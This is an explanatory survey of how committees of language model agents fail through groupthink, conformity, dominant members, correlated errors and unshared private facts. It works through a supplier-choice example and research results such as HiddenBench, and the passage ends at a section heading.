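# Groupthink, dominant agents and network effects in committees of language model agents

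## What a committee of language model agents is and how it goes wrong

A committee of language model agents is a group of language model instances that exchange messages about one question and return one joint answer. The members may be copies of one model or different models, and each has its own prompt (the instructions it receives), context (all the text the model reads before it writes) and answer. Developers build committees to answer questions, check the work of other systems and advise on medical and financial decisions, hoping that several members will catch mistakes that one would miss. Committees also fail in their own ways, because the members can settle on an error they all share, overlook a fact that only one of them has, or follow whichever member is the most forceful or has the most influential position in the group.

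### One run, step by step

Suppose a maker of coffee machines asks a committee of five agents which of two firms, Alder or Birch, should supply its pumps. All five members receive both quotations. Alder quotes €4.10 a pump and Birch €4.40, but a note at the foot of Alder's quotation adds €0.60 for freight, which makes Alder more expensive. Each member also receives its own file on cost, quality, delivery, contract terms or the suppliers' finances. The delivery file, which only one member can read, shows that Alder shipped four of its last six orders late. Nothing in the other files favours either firm, so Birch is the right choice.

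At the start of the run, a controlling program sends the question to each member separately, and each writes a recommendation with reasons before seeing anyone else's. A careful developer keeps these first answers, since they are the only record of what the members would have recommended alone.

Next, the program copies the members' answers into one another's prompts. Members communicate only through this copied text, which appears under whatever heading the program gives it. The developer therefore decides who receives whose messages (the committee's topology), what order the messages appear in, whether they are labelled with job titles, and whether a summary replaces the full text.

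Each member then reads the new text and answers again, either keeping or changing its recommendation. The program repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds or until the members agree. If five members answer once in private and twice after reading one another's answers, they produce fifteen answers, where a single agent would produce one.

The last component is the decision rule, the procedure that turns the members' answers into one. Suppose three members end with Alder and two with Birch. A majority vote gives Alder, and a strict consensus rule gives no answer. If the committee has a chair (a member with the power to decide), it recommends whatever the chair prefers.

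### Where committees work, and why people expected them to help

Some commercial products for answering questions come close to this pattern. According to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026), Perplexity's Model Council sends one question to three models at once, and a separate model then reviews the results. On that description, the three models do not discuss anything, so they are a committee only in a loose sense. xAI offers a version of its Grok 4.20 model that coordinates a team of agents to search for information, cross-check it and write a joint answer. Other groups of agents judge outputs. *POIROT* (2026) has a system's agents audit that system's failures, and lists single-evaluator bias among the weaknesses of relying on one model as judge.

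In medicine, researchers have organised agents into simulated hospitals and tumour boards, which are meetings where specialists decide a cancer patient's treatment. Many of these systems make one agent the moderator or final decision maker, according to *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026). In investment, TauricResearch's *TradingAgents* is an open-source framework in which agents with different specialisms argue for and against a trade before they reach a recommendation. Geeky Gadgets' *Build a AI Trading Desk That Debates Signals, Risk & Timing* calls it unsuitable for live trading. A Russian company offers retail investors an "AI investment committee". Users can put their own arguments to the agents in the first round, and the agents take them into account in the second, according to the company's announcement in CNews, *«Нейроинвест» выпустил новую версию ИИ-инвесткомитета*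 (2026).

The debate protocol behind many of these designs goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They had several copies of a model answer a question independently, pasted each copy's answer into the prompts of the others, and asked for a new answer. The shorter of their two prompts ended "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response". Their protocol has no judge, unlike the scheme that Irving, Christiano and Amodei called "debate" in 2018, in which AI agents argue and a human judges.

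Du and colleagues compared the expected benefit to that of a student solving an exam problem by two methods. The student can be more confident if the results match, and goes back over the steps if they differ. Copies of one model often give different answers when the model is unsure, so comparing the answers should expose weak points. In some runs, the committee also reached the right answer after every copy had begun with a wrong one, which a vote among first answers cannot do.

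The main experiments used three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and two rounds. On a hundred arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among separate answers got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On a hundred school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. The arithmetic result is good evidence that the agents benefited from reading one another's work, beyond the benefit of having three attempts. The school mathematics result is much weaker evidence, because debate's four-point lead over voting is about the size of the paper's error margins (3.5 and 3.9 points).

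Later work has been less encouraging. *POIROT* summarises it as showing that one well-prompted agent does as well as the best forms of discussion on most tests of reasoning, and that debate does not reliably beat combining independent answers. Even in the original experiments, Du and colleagues found their agents "agreeable". The copies usually converged on one answer, which was sometimes wrong, and then confidently affirmed that it was correct and consistent with everyone else's.

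### Groupthink, conformity, capture and shared error

Bad agreement is commonly called groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term to a wide public in 1971 to explain failures of American policy such as the Bay of Pigs landing. In 1972 he defined it as what happens in a close-knit group when members' "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action" (quoted by EBSCO).

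Janis's full theory claims much more than this definition, and the evidence for the rest is thin. As Aldag (2022) describes it in *Groupthink*, the theory holds that group cohesion, stress and faults such as a biased leader together produce symptoms such as self-censorship and an illusion of unanimity, which lead to poor decisions. Janis worked from case studies. When Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in an experiment in 2000, two held up and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Aldag does not object to using the word for an excessive striving for agreement, as long as people do not treat examples of it as support for the whole theory.

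That narrower sense is the useful one for agents. Groupthink in a committee is agreement that members reach because they seek or copy agreement, without examining contrary evidence. "Seek" here refers to what the members write and how it changes when other answers appear in their contexts. This behaviour does not establish that a model wants approval or fears a quarrel. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the danger of anthropomorphism, but also think it is increasingly meaningful to ascribe dispositions to AI systems.

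There is some direct evidence that an agent given a human label does not show all the behaviour of people with that label. Bai and colleagues gave the chair of a simulated surgical department a prompt that described only the traits of an autocratic person, such as self-esteem that depends on being right. Psychology predicts that such leaders decide quickly, ignore warning signs and drop their fallback plans. The chair did only the first of these.

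Suppose now that the five agents recommend Alder, the wrong supplier. The verdict alone does not reveal what went wrong.

The choice may be a shared error, which the members made without influencing one another. In this case, all five members, including the delivery member, overlook the freight note, take €4.10 as the full price and choose Alder in their private first answers, because the apparent saving seems to outweigh the late shipments. A vote before the first message would produce the same verdict, and the members miss the chance to correct their mistake during the discussion.

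Now suppose two members notice the freight note and answer Birch, while the other three answer Alder. After the first exchange both switch to Alder, although none of the other three has mentioned freight. If the others' answers caused the switch, the two members conformed. Conformity means changing an answer because of what others answered, whether or not they gave good reasons. A developer can check for it by running the same two members again with the other answers removed or reversed. Psychologists knew about conformity in people well before Janis, notably from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Conformity is not always harmful, since a member that missed the freight note would do well to copy one that had read it.

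Groupthink concerns the exchange as a whole. Suppose the first answers are again three to two, and the delivery member reports the late shipments. The next member to reply calls the delays manageable, another proposes wording that everyone can accept, and by the last round the members are improving the case for Alder without having checked the delivery record or the price. Conformity is often part of groupthink, but it need not be. A delivery member that favoured Alder from the start might omit the late shipments because the others already agreed, so contrary evidence would go unexamined even though no member changed its answer. *GILCID*, a framework for measuring groupthink in groups of language model agents, also separates the conformity of individual models from group-level effects. In its experiments, decisions and stated positions shifted in ways that resemble human groupthink.

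In the last version, four members privately choose Birch, but the chair chooses Alder and rules for it. Capture is when one member largely determines the joint answer through position, role or persuasion. Bai and colleagues tested the effect of role in the surgical department by replaying identical reports on 20 published cases and varying only the prompts of the chair and its deputy. A chair with autocratic rules of conduct chose to operate at once in 93% of runs, compared with 57% for a chair without a persona and 2% for one with avoidant rules. Surgery remained the plan in at least 88% of rulings under every persona, so the chair mostly changed the timing of the operation.

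A member with no formal authority can also capture a committee by persuading the member that decides. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that receives its peers' arguments and then makes the final decision. Its accuracy fell when more of the peers were adversarial, when the peers were more capable and when their arguments were longer. The effect of numbers looks like conformity, while the effects of capability and length suggest how a single forceful member could get its way. Conformity and capture overlap here, because a persuasive member captures a committee by getting others to change their answers.

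These histories are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. Telling members to speak freely will not help if all five misread the quotation independently. Adding a member built on a different model might help in that case, but it will do little in a committee whose chair overrules everyone.

### Conditions that make failure more likely

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors for groups of AI agents. By risk factors they mean mechanisms that can cause failures largely regardless of the agents' goals. Information asymmetries, network effects and selection pressures are the most directly relevant to committees.

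Hammond and colleagues define information asymmetry as a situation in which interacting agents have different levels of information relevant to a joint action. Their standard example is the used-car trade, where the seller knows the car's condition and has a reason to hide it. Committee members usually have no such reason, but Hammond and colleagues note that limits on time or message length can stop even agents with a common goal from sharing information. For example, four members cannot weigh Alder's late shipments unless the fifth mentions them. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) used tasks where the shared facts favour a wrong option and the facts that individual agents hold alone reveal the right one. Groups reached 30.1% accuracy, against 80.7% for single agents that held all the facts.

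Network effects arise when the properties of individual agents and connections, the pattern of connections and the behaviour of the whole group affect one another. Studying each agent separately does not reveal them. If the five agents pass summaries down a chain, "€4.10 plus freight" can reach the last member as "€4.10", even though each summary looked acceptable to the agent that wrote it. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A current model might lose much more or less in a plain summary, because GPT-3.5 is old and some of the rewrites were meant to be humorous. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in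 LLM multi-agent systems*, found that coordination can also amplify the biases of individual agents, overturn them, or create biases that the agents did not have alone.

Selection pressures determine which characteristics and behaviours persist in a system over time. For language models the strongest is training, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to score higher on some objective. Developers and users add further pressure when they keep some agents and discard others. If the coffee-machine maker replaced, every few months, the member whose first answers most often differed from the final verdict, the member with the awkward delivery file would probably be among the first to go, even if nobody intended to remove dissent. Training may have a similar effect before a committee meets. Du and colleagues suggested that their agents were agreeable perhaps because developers had trained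 the model to follow instructions or to please human raters.

Hammond and colleagues also include homogeneity among network effects. Few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models. As a result, many agents run on the same model or similar ones and are liable to fail together. A committee of five may then have much less independent judgement than five independent members would. Its effective number of members is the number of independent, equally weighted members whose average would be as precise as the committee's.

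The idea is easier to see if the members give estimates instead of verdicts. Suppose each of the five members estimates the yearly cost of buying from Alder, with errors of about the same typical size, and the committee reports the average. The effective number is five if the errors are unrelated, because estimates that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. It falls to one if all five members make the same error, since nothing cancels. Unequal influence also lowers the effective number. If the errors are unrelated but the chair's estimate counts for nine tenths of the average and the other four members share the rest equally, the effective number is about 1.2.

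## Choosing members whose errors differ

The usual argument for asking several members instead of one goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and adding voters brings its accuracy closer to 100%.

Take five members choosing between two suppliers, each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five members are right. Three right members can be chosen in ten ways, four in five ways and five in one, so the probability is

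10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The majority is right 83.7% of the time, almost 14 percentage points more than a single member. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority is less accurate than a single member, at 31.7%.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. It means that one member's mistake on a question does not change the odds that another member gets the same question wrong. Language models learn from overlapping text and by similar methods, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

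### What correlation costs

The cost is easiest to calculate for estimates that a committee averages. Suppose n members' estimates have errors with the same variance σ² (the average squared error, if the estimates are not biased), and the errors of every pair have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the average is then

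(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of members:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.5, five members count as 5/3, or 1.67, independent members, and twenty count as 20/10.5, or 1.90. No committee with that correlation can reach 2, because the effective number stays below 1/r.

This formula gives the variance of an average and does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. Two committees of five can have the same effective number, 1.67, and very different majority accuracy, even if every member of both is right on 70% of questions and every pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the first committee, all five members are right on 49% of questions, exactly three on 35% and none on 16%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. In the second, all five are right on 56% of questions, exactly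 two on 35% and none on 9%, so the majority is right only 56% of the time. The gap arises because the members who are right on the divided questions outnumber the others only in the first committee.

### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. So were more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures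 differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

Several newer measurements come from panels of judges, models that separately label or grade something and then vote. The judges do not read one another's answers, so conformity cannot explain the mistakes they share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for e-commerce. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured forecasting errors instead of votes.

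| Source | Members | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

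The last effective number comes from putting the measured correlation of 0.77 into the formula. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matters most for anyone building a committee in late 2026. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the comparisons, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68) because such accurate models make few mistakes to count.

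Some of this overlap must come from questions that are hard for everyone. Kohli tried to measure that part by grouping questions by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate by majority vote, but the real panel was 72% accurate. Differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. However, the "right" answer was whatever most annotators chose, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. The cause of the overlap makes little difference to a committee that votes, since all nine judges can agree on a wrong answer either way. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

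### Whether similar explanations show shared errors

In many committees, every member is the same model with a different role prompt. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026) measured how much the reasoning of such members differs. Three agents ran on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, with prompts for a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert. Each agent wrote a short explanation for each of 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

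A second model, called an encoder, turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings as if they were arrows from the same starting point. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average across pairs of members was 0.888.

Effective rank describes how many directions the three arrows spread across. The calculation breaks the set of arrows into perpendicular directions, divides each direction's singular value by the sum of all the singular values to get its share p, and takes exp(−Σ p ln p). The result is 1 if all three arrows point the same way and 3 if they are equally long and at right angles to one another. Patel found an effective rank of 2.17 and named the pattern representational collapse.

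The effective rank of 2.17 differs from the effective number of members, though Patel comes close to equating them in describing such a committee as having the diversity of roughly two independent chains of reasoning. Any three vectors of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.888 have an effective rank of about 2.2, so the effective rank adds little to the cosine. If 0.888 were a correlation between errors, the effective number of members would be 1.08. But neither the cosine nor the effective rank takes account of whether the answers were right.

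Similar wording is weak evidence of correlated error. Explanations of the same problem use the same names and quantities and most of the same steps, so they will look alike even if one contains a mistake that changes the answer. Explanations that read differently can also share a mistake. One member of the purchasing committee might recommend Alder in a two-line calculation and another in a page about value for money, when both have missed the freight charge.

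Patel's other results also suggest caution. A different encoder gave a higher average similarity, 0.908, on a subset of 50 questions. Patel also gave more weight in the vote to members whose embeddings were farther from the others. Making the embeddings orthogonal first did not help, since accuracy was 83% with that step and 87% without it. Repeated runs of one method differed by one to three points, so this gap may be mostly noise. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* recommends checking, on a separate sample, whether distance between embeddings correlates with disagreement between answers. Without that check for the task at hand, the average similarity of 0.888 shows only that the role prompts changed the members' explanations rather little, which is a reason to count the mistakes they share.

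### One model, one family or several

Giving one model several personas is the easiest option, but the evidence that it helps is weak. *MARS* (2025) tested personas such as "conservative" and "aggressive" for agents that review another agent's answer. The personas improved results on only one test, and only slightly. Ordinary randomness already made the reviews differ, and the aggressive reviewers often criticised correct answers until the system changed those answers. In *SynthAVE*, a new prompt added little compared with a new model family (a developer's line of related models).

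Giving members different jobs changes more than giving them different personas. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared dividing the work with asking one model repeatedly, using 300 claims and the same evidence throughout. A single model with nine billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly. Asking it five times with the passages in a different order, and taking the majority verdict, raised this to 196. Using proposers and an auditor, and keeping the single model's verdict when they reached none, gave 195 with similar compute. A developer who wants several roles should at least check that they do better than asking one model five times.

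The evidence is less clear on whether members should come from different model families. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within the same family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller gap, about 0.44 against 0.39, and the three most correlated pairs were all of models from different families (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60). Hossain and colleagues found almost no gap among the most capable models, with correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the auditor in their fact-checking procedure with a model from another family, its verdicts became neither more accurate nor more independent of the single judge's.

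One experiment found an advantage in choosing models from the same family. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 models on difficult science questions by voting, by using a judge and by sending each question to one chosen model. Adding models nearly always lowered accuracy relative to the best model in the group. Groups from one family did best on this measure, mostly because their accuracy fell the least. But the measure compares a group only with its own best member, so a family of mediocre models can do well on it and still be a poor choice overall.

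The evidence for mixing models is better when the members are about equally good, and the benefit then seems real but small. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) held the number of model calls fixed and found that varied groups outperformed larger groups of identical agents. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the single best model. The error correlation was 0.42 in the mixed group and 0.80 among the repeated answers. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average and was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics problems, its lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

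These comparisons mostly concern answers that members give separately. When members discuss their answers, mixing models can also affect whether the group settles on an early answer and whether members place more trust in others from their own model family.

### The cost of a weaker member

Members that are much weaker than the rest can make a committee less accurate even if all members' errors are independent. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, all independently. The majority is right if both weaker models are right (36% of the time) or if they split and the strong one is right (0.48 × 0.9, or 43.2%). The committee is therefore right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong model alone.

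With real models, the majority is often less accurate than the best member. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, and the majority was on average ten points less accurate than the best member on a hard test and two points less accurate on an easier one. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026), groups of three drawn from 30 models beat their best member in only 10% of cases. This comparison slightly favours the best member, because it is picked with hindsight. When Kim picked it on half of the questions and compared on the other half, the share rose to 19%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that repeated answers from one strong model can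 also beat a mixture, particularly when the mixed models vary in quality.

A higher effective number can hide this drawback. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six of the most capable ones. The effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from counting ties as wrong, since six judges can tie and eleven cannot. A committee of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, with an effective number of 1.4. On a second set of questions, about safety, where the most capable models had a much smaller advantage, the committee of eleven did best, at 71.3%.

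Choosing members by a diversity score is risky for the same reason. One score that Kim examined, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, tracked the models' average inaccuracy almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99), so a developer who maximised it would mostly select inaccurate models.

A model's label or size is also a poor substitute for testing it. Marjanović and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama model with eight billion parameters beat versions specialised in physics and chemistry, even in those subjects. In a fact-checking experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the larger judge got 156 claims right, thirty fewer than the smaller judge from the same family, mainly because it declined to decide far more often.

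The coffee-machine maker could instead give each candidate model the same past purchasing questions, whose answers are known, and record which questions it gets wrong. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 questions, though very accurate models need more because they make fewer mistakes. It would make sense to start with the most accurate model and add another only if it is nearly as accurate and fails on different questions.

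The company should also count the questions that every candidate gets wrong, because voting among their answers cannot produce a correct one. Pairwise correlations do not determine the share of such questions, which was 16% in one of the imaginary committees above and 9% in the other. Chen found that all of 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems. The share also depends on the format of the test. When 79 science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each correctly, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on ten. A purchasing committee that has to write a recommendation should therefore be tested on written recommendations.

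## Getting privately held facts into the discussion

Members whose errors differ can correct one another only about facts they can all see. If a fact is in only one member's file, as Alder's late shipments are, the others cannot see it until that member mentions it. Psychologists have studied this problem in people since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment on groups whose members held different facts about the same decision.

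Psychologists call a task a hidden profile if the facts all members share favour a wrong option and the unshared facts, each known to only one member, reveal the right one. According to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents tell one another, a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups given hidden profiles discussed shared facts much more than unshared ones. These groups were also significantly less likely to find the right option than groups whose members all had every fact.

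### A choice that no member gets right alone

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate after heavy rain. They can choose to go to West City across a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails.

All four agents have the facts about these routes and four other facts. West City's hotels are ready with supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, the school at North Hill is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. These seven shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. Each agent also has one fact that the others lack.

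| Agent | Private fact | Why it misleads or seems harmless alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | The bridge is still open |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water | Agent 2 does not know how high the river is |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel | A truck on the road is no obstacle |
| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck | Agent 4 does not know where the truck is |

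Agents 1 and 2 could together work out that the bridge is about to flood, and agents 3 and 4 could work out that fire has closed the tunnel. That leaves only North Hill, because the mudslide did not reach the driveway. If only agents 1 and 2 shared their private facts, the group would have a good reason to switch from West City to East Town, which is also wrong.

Li and colleagues gave three hand-written tasks of this kind to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted for fifteen minutes and earned money for right answers. People chose correctly 12.5% of the time before the chat and 38.5% afterwards, while those who had every fact from the start did so 60.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion, 23.3% afterwards and 73.3% when they had every fact from the start. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap between partial and full information for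 people, and a little under a third for GPT-4.1. The comparison is rough because it covers only 24 human groups and one model, but it shows that people find these tasks hard too.

### Results for fifteen models

The full benchmark has 65 tasks, most of them for four agents. The agents vote privately, exchange messages of one or two sentences, and vote again. Accuracy is the share of individual agents that pick the right option.

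Li and colleagues tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy and single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%, but results varied widely between models. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, reaching 67.1% after discussion. This was a gain of 45.4 points, though still 31 points below its accuracy with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning finished 75 points below its own accuracy with all the facts. The GPT-5 variants did not do much better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini, although they were better at solving the tasks with full information. A developer therefore cannot choose models for such groups by their individual scores.

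In the transcripts, agents built on the better models remarked when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew. Agents in weaker groups agreed on East Town before sharing their private facts. This difference may partly explain the spread.

Longer discussions did not solve the problem. On the three hand-written tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 10.8% after five rounds, 20.0% after ten, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. Li and colleagues take the final drop as a sign that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the last two figures have margins of 6.9 and 3.3 points, so the drop could also be due to chance.

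Some changes to the prompt helped more. Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still well short of 73.3%. Asking them to cooperate or to reason step by step left accuracy between 20% and 24%, and asking them to be confrontational left no group with a majority for the right option.

Larger groups gained less from discussion, though the decline was uneven. Discussion added 34.8 points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four, 6.4 in groups of five, 19.7 in groups of six and 0.6 in groups of seven. Each figure for groups of five, six and seven comes from only five tasks, and the tasks differ from size to size.

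The way the tasks are generated also gives a reason to expect this. Each member gets one private fact, and every one of those facts is necessary. If each fact had an independent 80% chance of coming out, a group of three would have all its facts 51% of the time and a group of seven only 21% of the time. Accuracy could therefore fall even if no member behaved any worse in a larger group. The result is a reason not to split a file among more members than necessary, but it does not apply to questions on which all members have the same facts.

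### Failing to state facts and failing to use them

A group can fail because its members never state their private facts, or because they state them and then reason badly. To find out which was happening, Li and colleagues had the program append everything each agent knew to its first message on 18 of the tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so most of the lost accuracy must come from what they choose to write.

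A newer model shows the same pattern. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on all 65 tasks with the benchmark's original instructions, two rounds of messages and the model's reasoning mode switched off. The majority vote was right in 24.6% of discussions, but the same model was right 89.7% of the time when it had every fact. A text search found only 1.7% of private facts stated in full. The search missed paraphrases, so the agents probably shared more than that.

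The discussions seem to have made correct choices less likely. When Imel and colleagues gave the complete transcript to a separate copy of the model, it chose correctly 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% when it had no notes. This is probably because the agents mostly repeated the shared facts, which favour the wrong option.

### Exchanging facts before deciding

Li and colleagues also tried a short procedure that neither tells members that their facts differ nor makes them disclose everything:

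1. Each member states one or two facts that bear on the decision, and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
2. The members do this a second time.
3. Each member summarises the strongest evidence and the uncertainty that remains.
4. Each member votes.

The table shows accuracy on the same 18 tasks. Li and colleagues did not try every method with every model.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
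|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% | not tried |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Program appends every fact | 92.6% | 98.2% | not tried |

These improvements are large, but the starting scores are oddly low compared with those on the full benchmark. Across all 65 tasks, ordinary discussion scored about 34% with GPT-4.1, 55.0% with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 39.4% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Either the 18 tasks were unusually hard or something else about the runs differed. The procedure would probably still help on the full benchmark, though by less than the 76 points it added for GPT-4.1 on these 18.

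The procedure also changes several things at once, since members state facts, argue against the front-runner and delay their votes. An experiment by Imel and colleagues helps separate the effect of asking for facts from that of the delay. They varied the instructions for the first round of discussion and measured how often a separate reader of the transcript chose correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, asking members to state their concrete observations before recommending anything raised accuracy from 30.8% to 55.9%. Forbidding recommendations in that round, without asking for observations, raised it to 40.5%, and doing both raised it to 59.0%. So the request for facts seems to account for most of the improvement. But with Qwen2.5-7B, none of these instructions produced a clear improvement. Both models are small and date from 2024, so a developer would have to repeat the test with the models in use.

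A program can enforce exact copying of facts. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), members have a tool that copies facts word for word onto a shared board, and the controlling program rejects any line that is not one of the task's facts. This would prevent a paraphrase from dropping "plus freight" from "€4.10 plus freight", but it would not make the delivery member report the late shipments.

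That would require the program to post each member's file itself, in which case the company might not need a committee. A single agent with all the facts costs less and did far better on HiddenBench than the average group. Splitting the facts makes more sense when the files are too long for one agent to read well, or when confidentiality rules prevent any one agent from seeing all of them. In those cases full disclosure is not an option, so the members have to choose what to pass on.

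### Adding a dissenter or a facilitator

If members agree too early, an agent told to disagree might keep the discussion open long enough for private facts to come out. (Separately, dissent can be part of the rule for reaching a decision.) Li and colleagues varied the number of agents told to disagree in groups of four, for five models.

One dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but adding more brought it back down to between 24% and 38%. GPT-5-Mini went from 0% to 27.8% with one dissenter and 36.1% with two. Gemini-2.5-Flash, however, fell from 88.9% to 30.6% with one. A dissenter has no special knowledge of which option is right, so it can break up agreement on a right answer as easily as on a wrong one. The results appear to come from only three tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's 88.9% on them without a dissenter is far above its 55.0% on the whole benchmark. They are a reason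 to test a dissenter before using one, but they don't support a general rule about how many to include.

A facilitator can intervene more selectively. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one in an experiment with 138 groups of three people, who had to choose the best of three job candidates. A language model followed the chat and, when it judged that this would help, summarised the discussion, prompted a quiet member or argued for an alternative. It had no access to the candidates' attributes. With the model, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each person privately.

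Disclosure does not fully explain the gain. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, not significantly more than groups without one, yet they chose correctly as often as groups with a shared facilitator. Córdova and colleagues found that both kinds of facilitation led to more messages of agreement and more unanimous votes, and they counted a group as successful only if all three people voted for the right candidate. Whether such a facilitator would help a committee of agents is an open question.

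### How much depends on the design of HiddenBench

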